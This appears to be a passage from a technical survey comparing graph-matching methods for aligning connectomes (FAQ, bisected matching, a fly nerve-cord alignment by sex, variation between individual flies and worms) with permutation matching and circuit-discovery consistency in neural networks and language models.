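Suppose both networks have $n$ nodes. The matrix $A$ holds the first network's connections, with the weight of the edge from node $i$ to node $j$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $B$ does the same for the second network. A pairing is a permutation matrix $P$, which has a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. A 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ pairs node $i$ of the first network with node $j$ of the second. The problem is to find

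$$\min_{P}\ \lVert A - PBP^{\top}\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $PBP^{\top}$ is $B$ with its nodes listed in the order of their partners. The expression squares the difference between each pair of matched entries and adds up the squares.

For example, one network might have edges 1→2 (weight 5), 2→3 (weight 2) and 1→3 (weight 1), and a second might have edges c→a (weight 4), a→b (weight 2) and c→b (weight 1). In each network, one node sends edges to the other two, and one of those two sends an edge to the other. The table compares two of the possible ways to pair the nodes of the first network with those of the second.

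| Edge | Weight in A | Weight in B if 1-c, 2-a, 3-b | Weight in B if 1-a, 2-b, 3-c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1→2 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2→3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1→3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3→1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3→2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Squared error | | 1 | 31 |

The same totals can be calculated from the overlap, which is easier to work with. The overlap is the sum of the products of each weight in $A$ and its matched weight in $B$. It is 25 for the first pairing and 10 for the second. The squares of all the weights in both networks add up to 51 under any pairing, and the error is 51 minus twice the overlap, so minimising the error is the same as maximising the overlap.

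### The FAQ algorithm

The nodes of two three-node graphs can be paired in six ways, and those of two twenty-node graphs in about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways. Graph matching is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds the best pairing. It is also difficult to improve a pairing gradually, because a point halfway between two pairings is not a pairing.

Vogelstein, Conroy and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Approximate Quadratic Programming for Graph Matching*, got around this second difficulty by allowing fractional pairings, in which node 1 might be 60% paired with c and 40% with a. The entries of $P$ can then lie anywhere between 0 and 1, provided that every row and column still adds up to 1. Their algorithm, called FAQ, works as follows:

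1. Set every entry of $P$ to $1/n$, so that each node is equally paired with all the nodes of the other network.
2. Compute $G = APB^{\top} + A^{\top}PB$. Each entry of $G$ measures how much the overlap would grow if one particular pair received more weight. The first term compares the two nodes' outgoing connections and the second their incoming ones, using the current pairing of their partners.
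3. Find the full pairing $Q$ whose entries in $G$ have the highest total. This is a linear assignment problem, like giving $n$ workers one job each when the value of every worker in every job is known. The Hungarian algorithm solves it exactly, in time proportional to $n^3$.
4. Replace $P$ with the mixture $\alpha P + (1-\alpha)Q$ that has the highest overlap, for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until $P$ hardly changes, then solve one more assignment problem to turn it into a full pairing.

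In the three-node example, the first $G$ depends only on each node's total output and total input, because all possible partners still count equally. Node 1 sends 6 and node c sends 5, and neither receives anything. Node 2 sends 2 and receives 5, and node a sends 2 and receives 4. Step 3 therefore picks the matching 1-c, 2-a, 3-b in the first round, and step 4 moves all the way to that matching. In a brain, many neurons have similar totals, so the algorithm needs more rounds, in which the identity of each neuron's partners matters.

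FAQ can stop at a pairing that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. The usual remedy is to restart it from different random positions and keep the best result. On 16 especially hard test problems, a single run never found the best solution, and the best of 100 runs found it for three. Vogelstein and colleagues also shuffled the 279 neurons of a *C. elegans* connectome 1,000 times and matched each shuffled copy with the original. FAQ restored the correct order every time, while three rival algorithms never did. This was easier than matching two animals, because the wiring on both sides was identical. FAQ is also slow on large networks. Vogelstein and colleagues estimated that matching 100,000 nodes would take about 20 years on a standard laptop of the time.

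### Pairing the two sides of a larval brain

A researcher who already knows some of the pairs can supply them as seeds, which the algorithm keeps fixed while it searches over the remaining nodes. In the example above, the seed 1-c reduces the six possible pairings to two. Seeds also help match the other nodes, because the algorithm can compare their connections to the seeded nodes, whose matches are already known.

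Most neurons in a fly have a mirror-image partner on the other side of the body. In *The connectome of an insect brain*, Winding, Pedigo and colleagues (2023) paired these neurons in the larval brain, using 406 known pairs from earlier publications as seeds. They ran the seeded version of FAQ from 50 random starting points, ranked the candidate pairs by how many runs had produced them, and reviewed each one by hand. The pairs that passed became seeds for another round, and the team repeated the process until no reasonable candidates remained. In the end, 93% of the brain's neurons had an identified partner. Most of the unpaired neurons were Kenyon cells, which belong to the fly's learning centre.

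The team then ran FAQ 20 times without seeds and checked how highly each neuron's accepted partner ranked among all the candidates. Both this test and comparisons of shape supported the pairs. The shape comparisons are more independent evidence, because the unseeded runs used the same wiring as the seeded ones. The team also used the pairs to find neurons that probably contained reconstruction errors, and proofread those first. This is an efficient way to find mistakes, but it could make the two sides look slightly more alike than they are, because it misses errors that happen to make two partners similar.

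Winding and colleagues matched the connections within the left half against those within the right half. In the published part of the larval connectome, however, about 35% of edges cross from one side to the other. Pedigo, Winding and colleagues (2023), in *Bisected graph matching improves automated pairing of bilaterally homologous neurons from connectomes*, added a second term for these:

$$\min_{P}\ \lVert A_{LL} - PA_{RR}P^{\top}\rVert_F^2 + \lVert A_{LR}P^{\top} - PA_{RL}\rVert_F^2 .$$

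$A_{LR}$ holds the connections from left to right, and the other matrices follow the same pattern. If a left neuron $i$ connects to the right-hand partner of $k$, the second term rewards pairings in which the right-hand partner of $i$ connects to the left neuron $k$. The algorithm stays the same except for extra terms in the formulas for the overlap and $G$.

Pedigo and colleagues tested this on five connectomes whose true pairs were known. Accuracy, the share of neurons paired correctly, rose by about 44% and 20% for the pharynxes of two *P. pacificus* worms, 29% for a hermaphrodite *C. elegans*, 15% for a male and 22% for the part of the larval fly brain. For *C. elegans*, matching chemical and electrical synapses together worked better than matching either alone. The team also withheld a fifth of the known fly pairs and used varying numbers of the rest as seeds. Bisected matching found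 more of the withheld pairs for every number of seeds.

Crossing connections improve matching only if they are similar in the two directions. In simulated networks with ten nodes per side, adding uncorrelated crossing connections lowered accuracy by about 29%, and adding correlated ones helped only when the correlation exceeded about 0.4. The correlation was at least 0.7 in all five real connectomes, but nobody can measure it in a new species before pairing the neurons.

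### Aligning a female and a male nerve cord

The ventral nerve cord is the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. In *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment*, Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues (2026) aligned a female's nerve cord with a male's using only the wiring. They had held a public contest to find a suitable algorithm. Entrants received two networks of about 19,000 neurons each, with no labels, positions or known pairs, and had to find the pairing with the largest weighted intersection. This score is the sum of the smaller weight from each pair of matched edges. In the three-node example, the good pairing scores 7 and the bad one scores 2.

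The winning entry used ACDC (alternating continuous and discrete combinatorial search), which alternates between continuous steps like those of FAQ and direct swaps of paired neurons. It is unrelated to the circuit-discovery algorithm of the same name. Because ACDC uses only wiring, it can match the left side of one animal with the right side of another and score as well as if it had matched left with left. Matsliah and colleagues prevented this by adding two artificial nodes to each network to mark left and right. Memory requirements currently limit the method to networks of at most 20,000–25,000 neurons.

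ACDC pairs neurons one to one, which is often biologically wrong. Of the 3,425 cell types shared by two male nerve cords, 34% have different numbers of neurons in the two animals. Matsliah and colleagues therefore treated the pairing as a first approximation. They listed the number of synapses each neuron has with every other neuron, and used the pairing to decide which entries in two lists to compare. To calculate the similarity of two neurons, they took the smaller and larger entry from each comparison and divided the sum of the smaller entries by the sum of the larger ones, giving more weight to well-matched partners. They then gave each female neuron the cell type of the most similar male neuron, so several female neurons could share one male counterpart.

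To find sex differences, the team took each neuron's highest similarity to any neuron on the other side of its own nerve cord and divided it by the neuron's highest similarity to any neuron in the other animal. A ratio near 1 means the neuron's best matches on the other side and in the other animal are about equally good. The team classed a cell type as dimorphic (present in both sexes but wired differently) if its median ratio was between 2 and 4, and as specific to one sex if it was above 4. Among neurons that lie entirely within the nerve cord, the team found 190 female-specific, 205 male-specific and 144 dimorphic types.

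Matsliah and colleagues chose the cutoffs of 2 and 4 because they correctly sorted the types that biologists already knew. They also compared two males and found that most neurons were about as similar to their counterparts in the other male as to their counterparts on the other side of the same nerve cord. This supports the method, but the same group produced both male connectomes using the same techniques. The male reconstruction used in the comparison between the sexes contains about three times as many synapses as the female one. The team normalised the synapse counts before aligning the networks, which corrects for an overall shortfall but may not correct for losses that affect some neurons more than others. Some of the apparent sex differences could therefore be technical artefacts.

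"Sex-specific" also has a narrower meaning here than in developmental biology. A neuron that exists in both sexes but has entirely different partners in each would count as two sex-specific neurons. Similarly, matching by wiring alone might miss that the worm neuron URB is homologous in two species. The team notes that molecular and functional studies will have to confirm its classifications.

Experts reviewed cases where wiring and shape suggested different matches. In a sample of 300, one reviewer preferred the match based on wiring in 62% and the best match by shape in 7%, and judged the two equally plausible in 26%. A second reviewer examined all 2,899 disagreements about cell type, comparing the match based on wiring with several of the best matches by shape, and preferred the wiring match in about 75%. Both reviewers belonged to the team, and the first looked at the neurons' partners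 as well as their shapes, which favours matches based on wiring. The results are still good evidence that wiring can identify neurons that shape alone would misidentify.

### Weight matching and activation matching

In machine learning, the main reason to match units is to merge models by averaging their weights, which permutation symmetry would otherwise spoil. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, proposed several ways to reorder one network's units first. Their weight matching looks for a permutation $P_\ell$ of each hidden layer that gives

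$$\max_{P_1,\dots,P_{L-1}}\ \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big\langle W_\ell^{A},\ P_\ell W_\ell^{B}P_{\ell-1}^{\top}\big\rangle, \qquad P_0=P_L=I .$$

Here $W_\ell^A$ and $W_\ell^B$ are the two networks' weights between layers $\ell-1$ and $\ell$. The angle brackets denote the overlap defined above. The inputs and outputs keep their order because a given pixel or answer category means the same thing in both networks.

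This problem is also NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, but a simple approximation works well. Start with the units in their original order. Then visit the hidden layers in random order, and for each one solve the assignment problem

$$P_\ell \leftarrow \arg\max_{P}\ \big\langle P,\ W_\ell^{A}P_{\ell-1}(W_\ell^{B})^{\top} + (W_{\ell+1}^{A})^{\top}P_{\ell+1}W_{\ell+1}^{B}\big\rangle$$

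while keeping the other layers fixed. Repeat until no layer changes. The first term compares the units' incoming weights and the second their outgoing weights, given how the neighbouring layers are currently paired. The whole procedure takes between a few seconds and a few minutes.

The formulas suggest that this method is close to matching connectomes, although Ainsworth and colleagues do not draw the comparison. The sum inside the brackets has the same form as FAQ's $G$, and the fixed inputs and outputs serve as seeds. Layers make the problem easier. Two neurons in a brain may connect to each other when neither has been matched yet, so changing one match alters the value of the other, and FAQ has to move in partial steps. Units within one layer of an ordinary network do not connect to each other, so once the neighbouring layers are fixed, solving a single assignment problem gives the best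 matching for that layer.

Activation matching ignores the weights. It runs both networks on the same $n$ inputs, records the activity of layer $\ell$ in matrices $Z^A$ and $Z^B$ with one row per unit, and pairs units that respond alike:

$$P_\ell = \arg\min_{P}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert Z^{A}_{:,i} - PZ^{B}_{:,i}\big\rVert^2 .$$

Matching units by their activity makes each layer a separate assignment problem that can be solved exactly, which avoids the NP-hardness of general graph matching. Because this method does not use the weights to match units, any agreement between the matched units' weights is a real finding. Connectomics can use it only if someone recorded neural activity in the animal before imaging its brain.

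In Ainsworth and colleagues' experiments, weight matching and activation matching performed about equally well. Sharma and colleagues later found that this holds for wide, fully trained networks, and that activation matching is generally more reliable in other networks. Weight matching depends on the largest weights. Deleting the smallest weights before matching made no difference, while deleting the same share at random made the match worse.

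### Interpolation as a test

Neither method uses the network's loss to choose the pairing, so the barrier (the rise in loss along the straight line from one network's weights to the other's) can be used as a separate test of the pairing. If two matched units do the same job, a unit with the average of their weights should do roughly that job too, and the barrier should be low. Researchers call two networks linearly connected if there is almost no barrier between them. Biologists have no equivalent test because they cannot build a fly with the average of two brains and observe its behavior.

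*Git Re-Basin* tested a 2021 conjecture that reordering their units would linearly connect almost all networks produced by ordinary training. The barrier disappeared for small networks trained on handwritten digits. It also disappeared for ResNets, a common type of image network, trained on the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset, but only when Ainsworth and colleagues made the networks much wider than usual. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, matching reduced the barrier by 67%. The team also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering could connect, so linear connectivity comes from how people train networks and does not follow from the architecture.

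*BUMP* (2026) reports that the original success was limited to networks that were 16 to 32 times wider than the baseline and used layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity, and that later work extended the result to networks with a different kind of normalisation or none. Matching has become a routine first step in some studies. In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, for example, Guan (2026) trained small classifiers on successive periods of social media posts and customer reviews, with ten seeds for each period, and aligned the hidden units before comparing the weights.

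A barrier can remain after matching even if the match is good. When two signals have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, their average has only three quarters of that variance. In a merged network, such losses can accumulate across layers until the activity is too weak for later layers to use. Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024), in *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, tried to merge image models that had been fine-tuned from two separately pretrained networks. Reordering the units helped only moderately, and the variance of the merged model's activity was wrong. Rescaling and shifting the activity to restore its usual statistics improved the merged models considerably, without changing how the units were paired.

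The search may also miss a good pairing. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ possible orderings, too many to check. Sharma and colleagues matched two image classifiers at the end of training and applied the same reordering to copies saved earlier. This lowered the error barrier from about 70% to between 3% and 8% at every stage, so a good alignment existed. Weight matching still failed to find one when applied directly to copies from before about the 80th pass through the data.

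If units corresponded consistently across networks, matching $A$ to $C$ and $B$ to $C$ should also match $A$ to $B$. Sharma and colleagues tried this with three independently trained networks and found much higher barriers between $A$ and $B$ than when they matched the two directly. The indirect barriers shrank as the networks became wider, and imperfect matching algorithms may explain them. So far, the evidence supports only matches between pairs of networks. A worm neuron's name is more useful than a pairwise match because it identifies the same cell in every animal of the species.

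### Rotations, split units and unequal widths

Transformers are harder to match because reordering is only one of the changes that leave their output the same. Apart from some details of normalisation, one can also rotate the whole residual stream and adjust all the weights that read from it and write to it without changing what the model computes. Each new coordinate is then a blend of many old ones, so a one-to-one pairing of coordinates between the two versions may not exist. The queries and keys inside an attention head can be transformed in a similar way. The nodes of a connectome cannot be blended like this because they are physically separate cells.

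Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, extended the search from permutations to rotations and other invertible changes of coordinates. This gave the first straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between independently trained image transformers. A permutation pairs each unit in one model with a particular unit in the other, while a rotation shows only that the two residual streams correspond as a whole. It still makes sense to pair the hidden units of an MLP block individually, because the nonlinear function applied separately to each one rules out arbitrary rotations.

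Differences in size complicate matching in both fields. The larval fly data that Pedigo and colleagues used had 942 neurons on the left and 938 on the right. They added four empty nodes to the smaller side, and the neurons matched with these had no partner. The same method would work for two layers of slightly different widths. It would work badly if one model had twice as many units as the other and divided the job of one unit between two, because one-to-one matching would leave one of the two without a partner. The approach Matsliah and colleagues took to cell types, which uses an initial one-to-one alignment to score the similarity of all possible pairs, looks better suited to that case. It would need some changes because a model's weights, unlike synapse counts, are often negative.

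### How much a good score proves

A matching algorithm returns a pairing for any two networks, even unrelated ones, and the pairing will show some agreement because the algorithm searched for it. A matching score therefore means little without a comparison, such as the one between two male flies.

The pairing with the best score is not always the true one. In simulations by Pedigo and colleagues, the correct pairing was known. When the crossing connections were only weakly correlated, bisected matching often found pairings in which these connections disagreed less than they did under the correct one. A better search would not have helped, because these wrong pairings scored better on the objective. Agreement between restarts cannot rule this out, since every run optimises the same objective. Checking the result against known pairs withheld from the algorithm, or against other evidence such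 as a neuron's shape or lineage, can expose the problem.

Independently trained models have no lineage to supply known pairs of units, so the matching has to be checked by interpolating between the networks. Interpolation tests all the pairs together, by their effect on average performance. Because weight matching is insensitive to small weights, units with only weak connections could be paired almost arbitrarily without much effect on the result. A behaviour that is rare in the test data could also disappear from the averaged network while the loss barely changed. A low loss barrier is therefore stronger evidence about two networks as a whole than about any particular pair of units, and separate tests are needed to determine whether the networks use the same mechanism for a given task.

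None of these studies matches circuits such as the one for indirect-object identification, but the tools would apply. That circuit has only 26 heads, so FAQ could run from thousands of starting points in little time. The edge weights would have to be measured effects, for instance from path patching, so they would depend on the kind of ablation and the score used. The established roles of some heads, such as the Name Movers, could be withheld from the algorithm to test whether it pairs those heads correctly, as Pedigo and colleagues did with a fifth of their known pairs.

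## How much two individuals differ, and two analyses of one model

Once researchers have paired the neurons of two brains, they can list every connection that differs, but the list is hard to interpret by itself. If a connection has 30 synapses in a female fly and 12 in a male, the difference could be due to sex, or it could be individual variation, since two females, or the left and right sides of one female, might differ by as much. A difference between groups is evidence about the groups only if it exceeds the differences within them.

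Differences within a group have two sources. Animals with the same genes still develop somewhat different wiring, and each animal's map contains errors, such as missed synapses and unattached twigs. Better images reduce the errors but not the biological variation.

### Which connections recur in another fly

Schlegel and colleagues compared three hemispheres: both sides of the whole-brain connectome and the one side covered by the hemibrain. They pooled neurons by cell type, so an edge in this analysis joins two types, and its weight is the total number of synapses from one type to the other. They set no minimum weight.

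The second brain contained 53% of the edges in the hemibrain. Agreement between the two sides of the second brain was only slightly better, with 61% of the edges on the left also appearing on the right and 59% of those on the right appearing on the left. Edges with more synapses were more likely to reappear. A single-synapse edge in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing in a given hemisphere of the other brain and a 16% chance of appearing in both, while edges of more than ten synapses reappeared over 90% of the time. These stronger edges are only 16% of all edges but contain about 79% of the synapses. So although nearly half of one fly's connections are missing in another, most of the wiring, measured by synapses, is the same.

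Expressing weight as a share of the target's total input partly corrects for differences in how completely two brains were reconstructed. On this measure, an edge that supplies at least 0.9% of the input has a better than 90% chance of recurring, and two flies differ hardly more than the two sides of one fly. The chance of recurring reaches 99% at about 2.6% of the input, or 31 synapses. Some edges above this level still fail to recur. For example, DNp42, a neuron that carries commands out of the brain, receives 34 synapses from one cell type on the right side of the second brain but none on the left or in the hemibrain.

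These figures describe the more repeatable part of the brain. The analysis covers 2,954 cell types that the team could match and leaves out the third of hemibrain types that it could not find again. It also excludes Kenyon cells because they vary widely. Pooling cells by type probably also makes the wiring look more repeatable, since an edge counts as present if any cell of one type contacts any cell of the other.

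A connection found in both brains can still differ in weight. Connections of 30 synapses in the hemibrain had 29 on average in the second brain, but a quarter of them had fewer than 13, and 5% had only one or two. Both flies were female, so the drop from 30 to 12 in the opening example is well within the variation between two animals of the same sex.

### How much of the variation is error

To estimate the share of error, Schlegel and colleagues simulated what reconstruction would do to two identical hemispheres. They started with the left side's edge weights and scaled them up to allow for missing synapses:

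$$\tilde w_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{c_r},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the observed number of synapses from type $i$ to type $j$, and $c_r$ is the fraction of receiving points in brain region $r$ that belong to proofread neurons. In the region where smell signals reach the Kenyon cells, $c_r$ is 52.5% on the left, so they multiplied the weights there by 1.9.

They then degraded this imaginary complete connectome by randomly sampling its synapses down to the original fraction, and by adding false synapses and removing real ones at the detection program's known error rates. They did this twice for each edge, once with the left side's completion rates and once with the right's, and repeated the procedure 500 times. The results show how much the weights on the two sides would differ if the biology were identical and only the errors differed.

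For 65% of the real left-right edge pairs, the observed difference fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated differences. One connection with 30 synapses on the left and 23 on the right, for example, is within this range. If errors were the only cause of asymmetry, about 90% of pairs should fall in the range, so some of the asymmetry is probably biological. Among the weakest edges, close to 100% of pairs did. The 65% is a proportion of edge pairs, not the proportion of variance caused by error.

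Schlegel and colleagues conclude from this, as a rule of thumb, that a difference in weight of 30% or less may be entirely technical. They derived it from edges of up to 30 synapses in a single brain, where both sides were imaged with the same microscope and processed with the same software. Two brains imaged by different methods probably need a wider margin. The simulation also treats errors as independent, but a patch of badly stained tissue can affect many synapses of one cell at once. Errors of that kind would be counted as biological differences.

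### A fly with too many Kenyon cells

The hemibrain has 1,917 Kenyon cells, the neurons in which flies store associations between smells and rewards or punishments. The second fly has 2,580 on the left and 2,597 on the right, about a third more per side. Cell counts elsewhere differ by about 5% on average. Most of the extra cells are of one subtype, KCg-m, which is almost twice as numerous in the second fly. Underfeeding may be the reason, because a lack of protein during larval life can increase the number of these cells.

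The wiring seems to compensate. Each KCg-m cell in the second fly receives signals from an average of 5.7 kinds of smell neuron on the left and 5.9 on the right, compared with 8.8 in the hemibrain. The average strength of these connections is about the same. Together, the KCg-m cells receive about 55% of the smell neurons' output to Kenyon cells in each of the three hemispheres. Each cell also receives proportionally less inhibition, so the balance of excitation and inhibition stays similar.

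There is a theoretical reason why fewer inputs per cell might suit a larger population. Schlegel and colleagues used a simple model in which the usefulness of the Kenyon cells for telling smells apart depends on the dimension of their joint activity $\mathbf h$:

$$\dim(\mathbf h)=\frac{(\mathrm{Tr}\,\mathbf C)^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf C^2)}.$$

$\mathbf C$ is the covariance matrix of the cells' activity. The dimension is 1 if all the cells rise and fall together, and grows as their activity spreads over more independent patterns. The number of inputs per cell that maximises this dimension is lower for the second fly's cell counts than for the hemibrain's, which agrees with the wiring. Earlier experiments that added Kenyon cells by genetic manipulation instead suggested slightly more inputs per cell, though the timing and the affected subtypes may have differed.

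This case complicates the use of one brain's two sides as a stand-in for two animals. The second fly has the surplus on both sides, so a left-right comparison would have missed it. A cell-by-cell comparison of the two flies would have found many differences, most of them caused by one change in cell number.

### Worms of different ages, and the two sides of a larva

The longest series of individuals comes from *C. elegans*. In 2021, Daniel Witvliet and colleagues published the brain connectomes of eight genetically identical worms of different ages, from hatching to adulthood, and examined which connections were stable and which changed. They found consistent developmental changes, but each brain was also partly unique. With so few animals per age, separating development from individual variation depends largely on the order of the ages. A connection that strengthens steadily with age is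 probably changing through development, while one that comes and goes more likely reflects individual variation or error.

Most researchers have had only one animal, so they have compared its two sides instead of comparing two individuals. Pedigo, Powell and colleagues (2023) describe the mixed results of such comparisons in *Generative network modeling reveals quantitative definitions of bilateral symmetry*. The group that mapped both sexes of *C. elegans* used left-right variation as a proxy for variation between worms, but also found that the left ASE taste neuron connects to AWC more strongly than the right one does, and confirmed this in another animal. In mice, the branching of the nerve fibres that supply one small muscle was no more alike on the two sides of one animal than in two different animals or in random branching patterns.

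"Symmetric" can also mean several things, and Pedigo and colleagues turned some of these meanings into statistical tests on the brain of a fly larva. They compared the networks on the left and right sides, each with 1,506 neurons, and ignored connections that cross the midline. They treated each connection as either present or absent and did not pair individual neurons across the two sides.

The simplest definition requires only that the two sides have the same density, meaning the same fraction of possible edges that exist. A stricter one sorts the neurons into broad groups, such as sensory neurons and Kenyon cells, and requires the probability of a connection from group $k$ to group $l$ to be equal on both sides. If $B^{(L)}$ and $B^{(R)}$ hold these probabilities, the hypothesis is $B^{(L)}=B^{(R)}$. A third definition allows for an overall difference in density:

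$$B^{(L)} = c\,B^{(R)},$$

with a single factor $c$ for all groups. The table gives the p-values, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that kind of symmetry held.

| Definition of symmetry | All neurons | Without Kenyon cells |
|---|---|---|
| Same density | below $10^{-23}$ | below $10^{-27}$ |
| Same group-to-group probabilities | below $10^{-7}$ | below $10^{-2}$ |
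| Same probabilities up to one factor | below $10^{-2}$ | about 0.60 |

The left side's density was about 0.93 times the right's. This difference is small, but with 2.27 million possible edges per side it is easy to detect statistically. It is unknown whether it reflects growth or a slightly less complete reconstruction of the left side. In the second test, seven group-to-group probabilities differed significantly, and all seven were higher on the right, as one would expect if the right side had more connections throughout. Only two differences remained after the correction for density, both in the outputs of Kenyon cells. Without those cells, the corrected test found no asymmetry.

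Whether the tests found a difference also depended on the choice of threshold. When Pedigo and colleagues deleted edges with few synapses, every test still found a difference until about 60% of all edges were gone, and the density test always found one. When they instead deleted edges that supplied a small share of the target's input, the density-corrected test stopped finding a difference once the weakest 20% were gone, and all the tests stopped above a threshold of about 1.25% of the input. Deleting edges leaves less data, which can raise p-values by itself, and a high p-value does not prove symmetry. But deleting the same proportion of edges by input share left less evidence of a difference than deleting them by synapse count, which loss of data does not easily explain. This fits earlier work on growing larvae, in which some connections' synapse counts rose three- to tenfold while their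 share of the target's input stayed fairly constant.

### Circuits that recur across examples and tasks

An AI model's weights contain no measurement error, but the circuits found in it still vary with the analysis. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this variation in five models of two to four billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect-object identification (IOI), a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and the easy and hard sets of school science questions from the ARC benchmark.

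For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every node and kept the top 10%. They did this at two levels of detail. The nodes were either whole components (heads and MLP blocks, 234 to 1,188 per model) or single hidden units of the MLP blocks, which they call neurons (about 230,000 to 350,000). A task's circuit $S$ consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of its single-example circuits $C_i$. Consistency is the average share of a single-example circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

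$$\text{Reuse}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

To measure specificity, they switched circuits off and recorded the loss of accuracy on 200 new examples. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss on task $A$ when task $B$'s circuit is off, the specificity gap is $\Delta_A^A$ minus the average of $\Delta_A^B$ over the other five tasks. A gap of zero means that switching off a task's own circuit lowers its accuracy no more, on average, than switching off another task's circuit. They also measured necessity, which is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of a random set of the same size and composition, as a fraction of normal accuracy.

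They scored the nodes by two methods. EAP-IG is a version of edge attribution patching that averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the slope with a signal that passes credit for the answer back through the layers by fixed rules.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
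| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Component circuits are consistent but hardly specific, and the reverse is true of neuron circuits. The pattern held when Li and Subramani replaced activity with its average instead of zero. Sparse-autoencoder features, which they tested only in Gemma 2 2B, did not avoid the trade-off either. The features were about as specific as that model's neurons, and their mean reuse was 17%, compared with 9% for the neurons.

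Much of the lack of specificity comes from MLP blocks. In the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, whatever the task. Removing the components that belonged to only one task's circuit usually hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when the components found only in its circuit were removed, while the other tasks lost 25%.

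In indirect object identification (IOI), a circuit can recur across examples without being necessary for the correct answer. In Gemma 2 2B, switching off the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the IOI examples left accuracy at 100%. Switching off each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the correct name vary between examples.

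### Two methods on one task, one method on two tasks

Li and Subramani found that circuits differed more between two methods of analysis than between two tasks. They compared circuits by their Jaccard overlap, the number of items two sets share divided by the total number of distinct items in both, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for disjoint ones. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for addition and for science questions overlapped by 0.56.

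Two random sets that each contain a fraction $q$ of the nodes have an expected overlap of about $q/(2-q)$, or 0.05 when $q$ is 10%, so 0.23 is well above chance. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks. A 10% circuit contains 24 components, and nearly all of those that EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks, so its circuits for different tasks overlap almost inevitably, which helps explain the 0.56. The component counts for the Llama and Qwen models imply an overlap between tasks of only about 0.4. In the two Llama models, the two methods' circuits for one task overlapped by 0.15 to 0.45, so the contrast between overlap across methods and overlap across tasks is much weaker there. The contrast doesn't depend on EAP-IG alone, because RelP's circuits for different tasks overlapped by about 0.38, which is also more than 0.23.

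The results for neuron circuits were closer to what one would hope. Circuits for different tasks overlapped by at most 0.19, except those for the two ARC sets. The circuits the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.16 on average, which is low but far above chance for sets that contain only about 1% of the neurons.

### The same task in other words

Changing the prompts while keeping the method also changes the circuit. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of each of four tasks. An IOI sentence, for instance, could mention three people instead of two, use the passive, or replace the names with letters. They ran EAP-IG on each version in GPT-2 small and two models of seven to eight billion parameters, keeping 5% of the edges. Circuits for versions of the same task overlapped by 0.30 to 0.66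 on average, depending on the task and model.

The circuits also worked less well on each other's prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for two-person IOI recovered 73% of the model's behaviour on its own sentences and 42% on three-person ones. Differences between circuits can be gradual. When the model had to recall which object was in which box, circuits for neighbouring positions in the list overlapped by as much as 0.76, and those for the first and last of eight positions by 0.41.

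Rai and colleagues then mixed two tasks, addition and the box task, in one dataset. Circuits found separately for the two tasks overlapped by 0.26, not far below the lowest overlap between versions of a single task. From an equal mixture, the method returned one circuit that recovered 90% of the behaviour on addition and 85% on the box task. Including just 10% addition in the dataset raised the circuit's score on addition from 6% to 87%. A faithful circuit can therefore combine two mechanisms without any sign of this in its score. To separate the mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. This worked well for mixtures of different tasks but less reliably for versions of one task.

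By comparison, drawing new examples from the same template makes little difference. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched four models for the circuit that determines whether a model continues a sentence such as "The bridge was inspected by the" with a person or a thing. They repeated the search with three samples of sentences, and the circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. When they counted names of people and things as the answers instead of common nouns, and dropped the final "the" to fit the names, the new circuits overlapped with the old ones by about 0.4 to 0.7.

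### The baseline for comparing two models

The table lists these overlaps. Its rows are not strictly comparable because the circuits differ in size, and some consist of edges while others consist of components.

| What changed between the two extractions | Overlap | Items | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of sentences | 0.8–1.0 | edges | Punzo and colleagues |
| Kind of answer | 0.4–0.7 | edges | Punzo and colleagues |
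| Version of the task | 0.30–0.66 | edges | Rai and colleagues |
| Discovery method | 0.23 | components | Li and Subramani |
| Task (addition or boxes) | 0.26 | edges | Rai and colleagues |
| Task (average of all pairs) | 0.56 | components | Li and Subramani |

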